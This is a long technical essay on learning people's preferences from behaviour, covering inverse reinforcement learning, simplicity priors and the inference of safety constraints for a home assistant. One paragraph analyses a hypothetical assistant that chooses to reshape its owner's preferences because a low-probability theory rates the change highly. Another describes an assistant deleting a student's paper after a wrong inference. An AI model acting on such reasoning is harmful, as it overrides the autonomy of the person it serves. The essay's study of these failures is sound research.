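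In physics, two theories with identical predictions are equally useful. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Two accounts of a person can predict the same behavior without being equally useful, because an assistant acts on the reward function as well as the prediction. A commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. She may want coffee, or she may want to drink less of it but be unable to wake up without it. By the same reasoning, an assistant could conclude that people want heroin, since those who try it behave as if they do, and that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it.

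### How much an ignorant assistant can lose

Caution offers only limited protection. Take any policy the assistant might follow, and add its regret under some reward function R to its regret under the negative of R. The policy's own value cancels, which leaves

regret under R + regret under −R = (best value under R) − (worst value under R).

At least one of the two regrets is half of the right-hand side or more. The right-hand side's largest possible value equals the largest regret any policy can have. So if every reward function is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible regret. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proved this for agents whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways, and Armstrong and Mindermann applied it to people whose planner is unknown.

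If rewards in the two-state example can range from −1 to 1, the worst mistake loses 2 units of reward in each state, or 4 per day. Tossing a coin for each decision guarantees a regret of no more than 2, and no policy can guarantee less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example in which an agent knows only that one of two states is valuable. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state is the valuable one.

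Learners usually get around results of this kind by giving some hypotheses more weight than others. Armstrong and Mindermann's more original contribution is to argue that giving more weight to short hypotheses doesn't work here.

### Why short descriptions do not exclude the degenerate pairs

Their argument measures a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. It goes as follows:

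1. Take the shortest pair compatible with the owner's behaviour, whatever that pair is like.
2. Run its planner on its reward function. The result is her policy, π.
3. To get the account in which she wants nothing, turn π into a planner that ignores its input, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere.
4. To get the account in which she wants to do what she does, turn π into a reward function that gives 1 for the action π chooses and 0 for any other, and add the greedy planner. Reversing both parts gives the anti-greedy pair.

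These steps need very little code in ordinary programming languages. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions and keeps the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions, nor the reversal of both parts of a pair, ever adds more than c bits. In such a language,

complexity of each degenerate pair ≤ complexity of the shortest compatible pair + c.

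If the shortest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, all three degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100 bits. Similarly, reversing both parts of the reasonable account, which negates its reward function, gives the opposite account. Reversing them again restores the original, so the complexities of the two accounts can't differ by more than c.

Several obvious fixes fail. A limit on the reward function's complexity still allows a reward of zero, which is as simple as possible, and a limit on the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could satisfy this rule by using one of the pairs in some states and another in the rest. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the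 policy itself. It doesn't exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs either, if we assume that a planner can read the program that computes the reward function.

### What remains a conjecture

These results show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, but not that a simplicity prior would favor them. The Solomonoff prior halves a pair's weight for every extra bit, so a difference of 100 bits, though small beside a million, could make the shortest pair outweigh a degenerate one by as much as 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If the shortest pair were the reasonable one, the prior would favor it. The argument therefore also requires the reasonable pair to be considerably longer than the shortest, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture.

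They support it in three ways. First, a reasonable account must specify the size of each human bias, and these sizes follow no obvious rule. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational. When researchers studied the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambling, people gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive what people want from how they behave, and they haven't found one.

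This evidence shows that a reasonable account is complicated, but a person's behaviour is complicated too. The conjecture requires the reasonable account to be longer than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. If people have wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, that program might contain both, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer versions of it. Similarly, scientists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions. They could treat the whole history as one law, but few would expect that to be the shortest description.

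The conjecture still seems plausible. Brains don't obviously contain a reward function and a separate planner, and there must be many ways to divide behaviour into these two parts using about the same number of bits. It would be lucky if the shortest were the one that people endorse. The problem of the opposite sign remains even if the conjecture is false. The reasonable account and its opposite may differ in length by a few bits. A difference of eight bits would give odds of 256 to 1, but those odds would depend on whether "maximise" or "minimise" is easier to write in the chosen language, not on anything the owner did.

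Reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, are similarly divided. One referee noted that the regret theorem was already known. The same referee called the complexity assumption in the submitted draft strong and unjustified, but was persuaded by a reply to the reviews that it was reasonable. Another referee objected that the paper made strong claims about people without any human experiments.

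### Maximum entropy and noisy rationality

Maximum entropy IRL doesn't produce the degenerate pairs, but the reason has little to do with entropy. In the bakery example, the weight of 2.08 is only the number that reproduces the owner's observed average. Treating it as a measure of how much she likes the bakery requires the assumption that she tends to choose what she likes. If β measures how strongly her choices depend on the reward R, then

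exp(βR) = exp((−β)(−R)),

so a person who dislikes the bakery by 2.08 and tends to choose what she dislikes would behave identically. The method excludes this reading because it requires β to be positive.

The assumption that removes the opposite account also makes the method treat habitual mistakes as preferences. If the owner stays up on 80 per cent of nights and β is 1, the method estimates that staying up is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than going to bed. Recording more nights makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

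*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. A learner that assumes only random errors can't tell this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong specific bias can be worse. If the learner assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

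A learner could instead apply maximum entropy to the accounts themselves, without assuming that people are roughly rational. If it gives equal probability to the five accounts in the two-state example, eating breakfast and skipping it have the same expected reward, as do staying up and going to bed, because each account that favours an action is balanced by one that opposes it. The assistant would be properly uncertain, but it would have learned nothing from her behaviour about what she wants.

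### What weakness would select

Bennett hasn't applied weakness to planners and reward functions. Judging from his definitions, whether weakness can separate what people want from the mistakes they make depends on what the learner counts.

If it counts the behaviour an account allows, the five accounts tie, because each allows exactly what the owner does. If it counts the reward functions that a planner leaves possible, the indifferent planner ranks first. Suppose each of the four rewards in the example can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. The indifferent planner is compatible with all 81. The greedy planner requires the action she takes to have a strictly higher reward than the alternative. In each state, 3 of the 9 combinations meet this requirement, so the greedy planner is compatible with 3 × 3 = 9 reward functions. The anti-greedy planner and the planner in the reasonable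 account are also compatible with 9 each.

The learner could also count what the assistant may do. In Bennett's 2026 paper, an account that permits a₁ actions in one state and a₂ in another has a weakness of

(2^a₁ − 1) × (2^a₂ − 1).

If the assistant may take any action with the highest reward, a reward function of zero permits both actions in each state, so its weakness is 3 × 3 = 9. The other four reward functions in the table permit only one action in each state, so each has a weakness of 1.

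A preference for weakness would therefore either leave the choice unsettled or lead to the first degenerate pair, the indifferent planner with the zero reward. On the most charitable reading, the learner should leave open what the owner wants, which would be accurate but wouldn't help the assistant decide whether to dim the lights.

### When a wrong model of behaviour does no damage

Skalse and Abate prove a more general limit. Suppose two reward functions lead to the same behaviour but call for different actions from the assistant. Any inductive bias that depends only on the behaviour must choose the same reward function in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. They conclude that if a method can't guarantee the right answer with one inductive bias, it can't do so with another. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that if two possible worlds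 produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies on the records alone will err with probability at least one half in one of the worlds, however many records it has.

Both results concern guarantees. A bias can still be right about most real people if it happens to suit them, and a model of human behaviour can be wrong in ways that don't matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. Suppose a person's true reward function R* produces behaviour g(R*), while the learner believes that behaviour comes from a different model, f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R′ for which

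f(R′) = g(R*).

The error is harmless if R′ always agrees with R* in the respects that matter. The weaker standard requires both to have the same best policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| The learner assumes people are | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent | a wrong value of β |
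| Maximising reward plus causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on entropy |

Suppose an owner likes tea best, then water, then coffee. She chooses tea half the time, coffee 40 per cent of the time because the machine is nearer, and water 10 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that she likes tea best but wrongly rank coffee above water. This mistake matters only when there is no tea, because the learner would then serve her coffee instead of water.

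The Boltzmann model can therefore identify the best action even when people make frequent mistakes, as long as they still choose that action more often than any other in the same situation. It gets staying up late wrong because the owner does it on most nights, so the model infers that the owner prefers it.

Skalse and Abate add in a later paper that, with any of the three models, even a tiny error about how much the person discounts the future or what her actions lead to can put the learned reward function at least half the maximum distance from the true one on their scale. This is the worst case, but it is a serious warning because people don't discount the future the way these models assume. They also prove that slight differences between real and assumed behaviour can cause large errors, but the proof uses people who care very little about anything, and such people are rare.

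The experimental evidence they cite is more encouraging. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models become more accurate. A bias that the learner knows about can even help. In one example, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the choice doesn't reveal which one is. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and so reveals which it is.

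### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The learner can't get these assumptions from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, which suggests people already share many of these assumptions.

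One candidate assumption is that what the owner says about sleep when she is rested counts for more than what she does at midnight. If she then says she wishes she went to bed earlier, that rules out the account in which she wants late nights. Without the assumption, her statement is just more behaviour, and whatever she wanted, there is some planner that would produce it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* also lists reliable declarations of preference, along with experiments and justified limits on the possibilities, among the ways to choose between accounts that fit equally well. Her statement helps only if the learner already has grounds to consider it reliable.

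Economists face the same problem with beliefs. An owner may stay up because she enjoys it or because she wrongly expects to sleep late the next day. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor can't all be identified from behaviour alone. A researcher who can treat the rewards as known may be able to recover the beliefs. In its example, a server in a sports match receives 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, so mistaken choices provide evidence about what the server believes. Rewards are harder to assume for household decisions, few of which have such an obvious aim.

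*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the same uncertainty over what an agent believes about the world, and examines which actions remain possible in new conditions without first identifying those beliefs. An assistant could similarly list what the owner might want under every plausible combination of beliefs and rewards, but the list would be useful only if some normative assumption kept it short.

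Preferences are also hard to separate from mistakes when people are still learning what suits them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. Even then, her choices in general reveal only which action she prefers in each state, not how she ranks the others. Inferring that ranking requires stronger assumptions about how she learns, such as that her early choices give some indication of how much she likes the options she later abandons.

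Once a normative assumption has excluded the accounts that nobody would endorse, simplicity, weakness and maximum entropy can help to choose among the rest. This is a smaller role than their advocates have in mind. Someone also has to supply the assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

### Evidence about how people think

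A learner might also examine how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

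Her reasoning could distinguish them. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls because it is below one half, she wants him to win. This evidence excludes accounts that produce the right action by the wrong steps, but using it requires the learner to tell which part of her thinking represents a chance of winning. Variables in a program have names, but somebody has to work out what each pattern of activity in a brain stands for.

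Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the model alone would not be enough. It would narrow the choice of rules, though, and a rule that matched the brain's steps would be easier to defend than one that matched only behaviour.

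### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn from examples how a person plans. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Half of the twelve kinds also acted with random noise. The network received 8,000 demonstrations.

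The researchers knew that the network would need some assumption, because it could otherwise model perfect play as a failed attempt to do badly. They tried two assumptions. One version received the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The other received no true rewards. It first trained on simulated optimal agents, which made its planner near-optimal, and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

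They measured how much of the available reward an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, and how well each method predicted a demonstrator's moves on new grids. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Reward collected, all demonstrators | Reward collected, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
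| Assume Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Learn from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Learn from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Learn without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |

Both methods that learned the planner with an extra assumption beat the fixed assumptions on average. The network without the near-optimal start predicted moves best but recovered almost none of the reward. It scored 2.6 per cent for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on the demonstrator. If so, it had learned something close to the indifferent planner. This is probably the clearest experimental sign that degenerate solutions are a practical danger, and that a developer can't detect them by checking how well a model predicts behaviour.

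The gains from learning the planner were smaller than the losses from using a neural network to represent it. When the demonstrator was optimal and the learner used an almost exact planning calculation instead of a network, the inferred rewards scored 98.1 per cent. The same calculation scored only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, so precise planning helps little if the model of the person is wrong. The demonstrators were simple programs with known rewards, so testing the method on people would require another way to establish what they really want.

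### Whether there is one answer to recover

Everything so far has assumed that the owner has a true reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who doubt that a single scale can represent a person's values, would question this. So does *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which argues that people often have several competing aims and that data collection forces them to choose between options they can't compare. One way they may do so is by mentally combining the aims with weights, so that an option's value becomes

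w × (value for the first aim) + (1 − w) × (value for the second aim).

Suppose a new electricity tariff scores 4 for saving money and 1 for staying with a supplier the owner trusts, while her present tariff scores 1 and 4. She prefers the new tariff when w, the weight she gives to saving money, is above one half, and her present one when it is below. If w depends on whether she has just read her bank statement or spoken to her supplier, she may choose each tariff half the time. A Bradley–Terry model would then give both the same score, as if she were indifferent. Yet she might care a lot about both aims and have no settled way of weighing them.

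In that case, asking her may help create the preference the assistant records. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their own values. It can then be unclear which answer is a mistake, and if she has no settled preference, no inductive bias could recover one. Some accounts are still better than others, because she would reject one in which she wants to be cold or to lose her savings. The uncertainty is greatest where her aims conflict.

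If an assistant can influence its owner's preferences, it may have a reason to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that can replace its owner's usual behaviour with the pursuit of a different, easily satisfied aim. Suppose it gives a 1 per cent chance to the theory that whatever she does after the change is what she truly wants, and under that theory the change is worth 1,000. If the change is worthless under the more likely theory, its expected value is 10. Leaving her alone might be worth 5, so the assistant would choose to change her. An account of her wants therefore needs to distinguish helping her form a preference from replacing it, even though both can lead to the same later behaviour.

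## Whether an unmentioned case should be read as allowed or forbidden

Any list of rules leaves some actions out, so anyone following it needs a default for those actions. One default, natural liberty, allows whatever the rules don't forbid, while another, residual prohibition, forbids whatever they don't permit. An assistant that has learned its owner's verdicts on familiar actions also needs a default for unfamiliar ones, even after a normative assumption has ruled out degenerate accounts of what she wants.

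Choosing the weakest rule about what the assistant may do amounts to natural liberty, where unmentioned cases are allowed. An older tradition in machine learning and psychology is to choose the narrowest rule that fits the examples, which amounts to residual prohibition, where unmentioned cases are forbidden.

### The range of rules that fit

In 1982 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described the choice with what he called a version space, the set of all rules in the learner's language that fit the examples so far. One rule is more general than another if it covers every case the other covers and more. The learner needs to store only the most general and most specific rules that fit, because every rule between them fits as well.

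When the owner approves of an action, the learner widens the most specific rules just enough to cover it and drops any general rule that doesn't cover it. When she disapproves, the learner narrows the most general rules just enough to exclude the action and drops any specific rule that covers it.

In the two-feature example, the boundaries start at "approve everything" and "approve nothing". The meeting that the assistant moved at her request widens the specific boundary to "both". The subscription she never asked for narrows the general boundary to "either". "Benefits" and "agreed" lie in between. (In a language that can join features with "and" but not with "or", "either" doesn't exist, and "benefits" and "agreed" form the general boundary together.)

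The version space shows where the rules disagree, but not which one to use. If the owner's real rule is one of the four, an assistant that acts on "both" will never do anything she would refuse, because the other three rules allow everything that "both" allows. The weakness proofs favour "either" because only wrong refusals count as mistakes in them.

### Why examples can favour the narrowest rule

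Suppose the owner says the assistant may buy oats, milk and jam without asking. The shop sells 100 items, of which 40 are groceries, including 10 breakfast foods. The rules "groceries" and "breakfast foods" both fit these three items, but if her rule were "groceries", it would be a coincidence that she named only breakfast foods.

Bayes' rule measures the coincidence. If she picks each example at random from the s items her rule covers, any particular item has a probability of 1/s, and n independent picks have a probability of (1/s)ⁿ. Therefore

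P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × (1/s)ⁿ.

Each example multiplies the odds in favour of "breakfast foods" by 40/10 = 4. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum named this the size principle. The table gives the probability of "breakfast foods", in per cent.

| Examples | Picked from her rule, equal priors | Picked from her rule, prior odds 10 to 1 for "groceries" | Picked regardless of her rule |
|---|---|---|---|
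| 0 | 50 | 9 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 29 | 50 |
| 2 | 94 | 62 | 50 |
| 3 | 98 | 86 | 50 |

In the last column, the assistant picks items at random from the whole shop and asks about each one. Every item has a 1 in 100 chance of coming up whichever rule is true, so this factor cancels. If three breakfast foods come up and she approves of them all, her approval doesn't favor the narrow rule.

People seem to generalise the same way when they learn words. They readily apply a new word to other dogs after hearing it used for one Dalmatian, but mostly restrict it to Dalmatians after hearing it used for three.

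The principle has a large effect on the two-feature example. Suppose the four kinds of action are equally common and the four rules are equally likely at first. "Both" covers one kind of action, "benefits" and "agreed" cover two each, and "either" covers three. If the assistant's examples are picked at random from everything the owner would approve of, and the first five all have both features, the probability of "both" rises from 25 to 94 per cent. The probability that she would approve of the tariff switch falls from 50 to 3 per cent. Even with the earlier simplicity prior, which gave "both" only 2.5 per cent, six such examples raise its probability to 63 per cent.

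But real records are rarely random samples of this sort. Suppose that every approved action in the assistant's record began as a request from the owner. She agreed to all of them, so an unrequested tariff switch could not have appeared there, and its absence is not evidence of what she wants. The absence of useless purchases is evidence, because she could have requested one. Under "both" and "benefits" she would request only beneficial actions, while under "agreed" and "either" she would request two kinds, beneficial and useless. After five requests that all benefited her, the probability that she would approve of the useless warranty is 3 per cent, while for the tariff switch it is still 50 per cent.

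### Permissions and prohibitions

The size principle has the opposite effect on what the assistant may do when the examples show what is forbidden. Suppose the owner tells the assistant not to throw away three particular papers, all of them personal letters. If the house contains 10 letters among 40 papers, the odds are 64 to 1 that her ban covers only letters rather than all papers. The assistant would then treat throwing away the 30 other papers as allowed.

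Gaus and Nichols, in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, describe experiments in which people taught prohibitions tended to infer that anything not forbidden was allowed (natural liberty), while people taught permissions tended to infer that anything not permitted was forbidden (residual prohibition). In other experiments, people taught one prohibition and one permission still leaned towards natural liberty, though less so if the new action could do harm.

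*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) tested 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six. Both groups generally drew the inferences that suited the type of rule they had learned, but children taught prohibitions were restrictive about new actions until age five. The participants were taught explicit rules, whereas an owner going about her day isn't choosing examples for her assistant. The assistant therefore has less reason to treat her omissions as informative.

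Weakness takes no account of how the examples arose, but it depends on whether the rule describes what is permitted or what is forbidden.

| Rule | Kinds of action permitted | Kinds of action forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| "either" | 3 | 1 |
| "benefits" | 2 | 2 |
| "agreed" | 2 | 2 |
| "both" | 1 | 3 |

"Either" is the widest rule about what is permitted, and "both" is the widest rule about what is forbidden. Similarly, suppose the assistant screens the owner's phone calls and has learned only that she wants to hear from her family and not from salespeople. Although her wishes are the same in both cases, the assistant connects every unknown caller if it follows the widest rule about which calls to connect, and blocks them all if it follows the widest rule about which calls to block.

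The difference is greatest when the assistant has no data. Bennett writes that the best hypothesis in that case is to assume nothing. An assistant on its first day is then allowed to do anything if hypotheses describe what is permitted, but everything might be forbidden if they describe what is forbidden.

Simplicity and maximum entropy are much less sensitive to this choice. "Approve if she agreed" and "refuse unless she agreed" are about equally long, and swapping approval with refusal leaves a probability of one half unchanged. A developer who prefers weak hypotheses must first decide which of the two lists the assistant is learning, and in the mixed cases that decision determines whether the assistant acts.

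### Adding only the constraints the data call for

Robotics researchers face the same choice when they infer constraints, meaning states, actions or features that an agent must avoid, from demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward function and a model of the environment that lacks the constraints. They use the model of behaviour from maximum entropy IRL, with R(ζ) as the total reward of a path ζ. A set of constraints C removes some paths. For N demonstrated paths ζ that C allows,

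P(demonstrations | C) = product of exp(R(ζ)) / Z(C)ᴺ,

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that C allows. If all paths have the same reward, Z(C) is proportional to the number of allowed paths, and the formula becomes the size principle. Every path that C removes makes the remaining ones more probable. Scobee and Sastry therefore point out that if any set of constraints is possible, the most likely one forbids everything that nobody demonstrated.

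To avoid this, they add one constraint at a time:

1. Calculate how often the agent would be expected to enter each state, take each action or encounter each feature under the current constraints.
2. Among the candidates that no demonstration violates, forbid the one that removes the most probability.
3. Measure how much closer the predicted paths have come to the demonstrated ones, using KL divergence. If the improvement is no greater than a threshold, discard the new constraint and stop. Otherwise repeat.

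Suppose the model predicts that an owner will cut through a neighbour's garden on 60 per cent of mornings, use the pavement on 37 per cent and take the canal path on 3 per cent. She then uses the pavement on all ten mornings observed. Forbidding the garden raises the pavement's probability to 92.5 per cent and reduces the divergence between the predictions and her behaviour from 0.99 to 0.08. Forbidding the canal path as well would reduce it by only another 0.08. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their examples, the canal path stays allowed, because she was predicted to take it so rarely that its absence is weak evidence of a rule against it.

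The guarantee covers how well the constraints explain behaviour. After two rounds, the constraints remove at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best possible pair would remove, and the guaranteed share stays above about 63 per cent for any number of rounds. This doesn't guarantee that the remaining paths are safe.

In a test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found constraints on a state, an action and a feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move. The omission does little harm on that task, but an agent with a goal in the opposite corner could break the ban often. The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method correctly inferred that there was an obstacle, but it left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked and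 wrongly marked three others.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use demonstrations of several tasks to make the learned constraints less strict. The tasks share constraints. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Demonstrations of several tasks also show more of what is allowed, so fewer harmless actions look forbidden.

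### Treating only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use a stricter default. Their demonstrators may all want different things, and the learner doesn't need to know what, as long as they all respect the same constraints. Each constraint limits the expected total of some cost, and each cost is a weighted sum of known features. If two policies A and B respect a limit, so does any mixture of them, because

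cost of the mixture = λ × cost of A + (1 − λ) × cost of B,

where λ is the share of A. The learner treats all mixtures of the demonstrated policies as safe and everything else as forbidden.

Suppose one housekeeper makes 20 minutes of noise and spends £10 a day, another makes 60 minutes of noise and spends nothing, and the owner is content with both. A policy halfway between them, with 40 minutes of noise and £5 of spending, is then safe, but one with 60 minutes and £10 might not be. If the owner's hidden limit is that minutes plus five times pounds must not exceed 80, the housekeepers score 70 and 60, the halfway policy scores 65, and the policy with 60 minutes and £10 scores 110. The method also excludes a policy with 20 minutes of noise and no spending, because it doesn't assume that less noise or spending is safer.

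Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the set is safe, even if the demonstrators pursued their own goals badly. They also prove that no larger set has this guarantee, because any policy outside the set is forbidden by some constraints that fit all the demonstrations. The reason for acting on "both" is similar, since the assistant then does only what every remaining account allows. If the demonstrators act optimally and their goals resemble those of the new tasks, the expected regret falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate.

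The guarantee depends on the choice of features. Benefit and agreement each score 1 when present and 0 when absent. A moved meeting scores (1, 1), and doing nothing scores (0, 0). The tariff switch scores (1, 0) and the warranty (0, 1), so neither is a mixture of the approved actions. But a policy that chooses the tariff switch half the time and the warranty the other half averages (0.5, 0.5). This is a mixture of the approved actions, so the assistant would treat the policy as safe. An owner who insists on both features would object every time. Her cost isn't a weighted sum of the two features, so the theorem doesn't cover her. A separate feature for each of the four kinds of action would fix this.

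In experiments on ten-by-ten grids, the method always produced safe policies and approached the best safe one as demonstrations accumulated. None of the methods that instead inferred a reward function learned safe policies, partly because rewards can't always replace limits. If an owner allows herself dessert on half of all days, any reward function that makes this policy optimal also makes having dessert every day optimal.

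In a driving simulator, the method learned from cars turning left and right at a crossroads and was then tested on going straight ahead. The car stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the car stopped before the crossroads. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes the method as unsuitable for the environments in its own tests.

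### Recent methods and what the demonstrator passed up

Two methods from 2026 use a default between these extremes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations instead of inferring constraints. The less familiar a state looks, the more a penalty replaces its ordinary reward. Training also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above a similar demonstrated step. The agent can still cross unfamiliar states, but it has a reason to return to familiar ones.

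They trained it on 40 human demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks. The table compares it with VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints, and with an agent trained on reward alone. Each cell gives the reward, then the safety cost.

| Task | Reward alone | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
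| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost on all four tasks, but the human demonstrators broke no constraints and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of them. SafeQIL's compromise still forbids some useful actions and allows some harmful ones.

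Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, sort unmentioned cases by whether the demonstrator had a reason to choose them. Their program learns from safe demonstrations how the environment responds to actions, then makes small random changes to the demonstrated actions and predicts the results. If a changed sequence would have earned more reward than the original, the program trains a neural network to treat it as forbidden.

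A short proof justifies this inference. An optimal demonstrator would have used the higher-reward sequence if it broke no constraint, so it must break one. The proof assumes an optimal demonstrator, a known reward function and correct predictions, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly. On five simulated robots, the method still produced 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE, an earlier method that was also given data from possibly unsafe behaviour. It is more practical than Scobee and Sastry's method because it works in large, continuous environments without a model supplied in advance. It doesn't replace the method of Lindner and colleagues, which doesn't require knowing the demonstrators' rewards and guarantees safety under its assumptions.

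The same test could apply to the electricity tariff. If an offer of the cheaper tariff has been on the owner's desk for a year, her failure to accept it is evidence that she objects to something about switching. But she may just have put off reading the letter, in which case a learner that assumes she acts optimally would wrongly infer that switching is forbidden. If she never received an offer, her not switching is no evidence either way, and the assistant has to rely on its default.

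## How far the description language decides the answer

Whether an assistant acts in an unfamiliar case can depend on whether its developers described what is permitted or what is forbidden. Developers also decide which features of an action the assistant records, which conditions have their own word, and which actions count as the same kind. The owner's verdicts don't settle any of these choices, but a different choice can change the answer each of the three biases gives.

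### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual defence of description length is the invariance theorem, by which the choice of language changes the length of any description by a limited amount. If U and V are general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof relies on interpreters, programs that run programs written in another language. Putting a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of the shortest LISP program that prints x gives a Python program that prints x. The shortest Python program is therefore longer than the shortest LISP program by at most the length of the interpreter, and a Python interpreter written in LISP gives the limit in the other direction. Neither interpreter depends on x, so both limits are constant, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats them as irrelevant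 for long enough strings.

The constant c can still matter for preferences, because an assistant chooses between accounts by the difference in their lengths, which can be small however long the accounts are. A constant of 10,000 bits is negligible beside an account of a billion bits, but it can exceed the difference between two such accounts. Under the earlier simplicity prior, one-feature rules are only about 4 bits shorter than two-feature rules, so two languages can easily disagree about which is shorter without violating the theorem.

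The constant has no upper limit either. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to reverse the ranking of two strings by altering a language so that one very short program runs the long program for the string that was harder to describe. Similarly, *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies short sequences, points out that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. (Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners assumes a "reasonable" language, which excludes such tricks.)

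With enough data, evidence outweighs any fixed number of bits. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, replies that enough data would outweigh almost any other bias in the same way. Kelly compares crediting simplicity for this to saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it. But when an owner has given no verdicts on mixed cases, the bias about those cases keeps its full effect.

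### One new word

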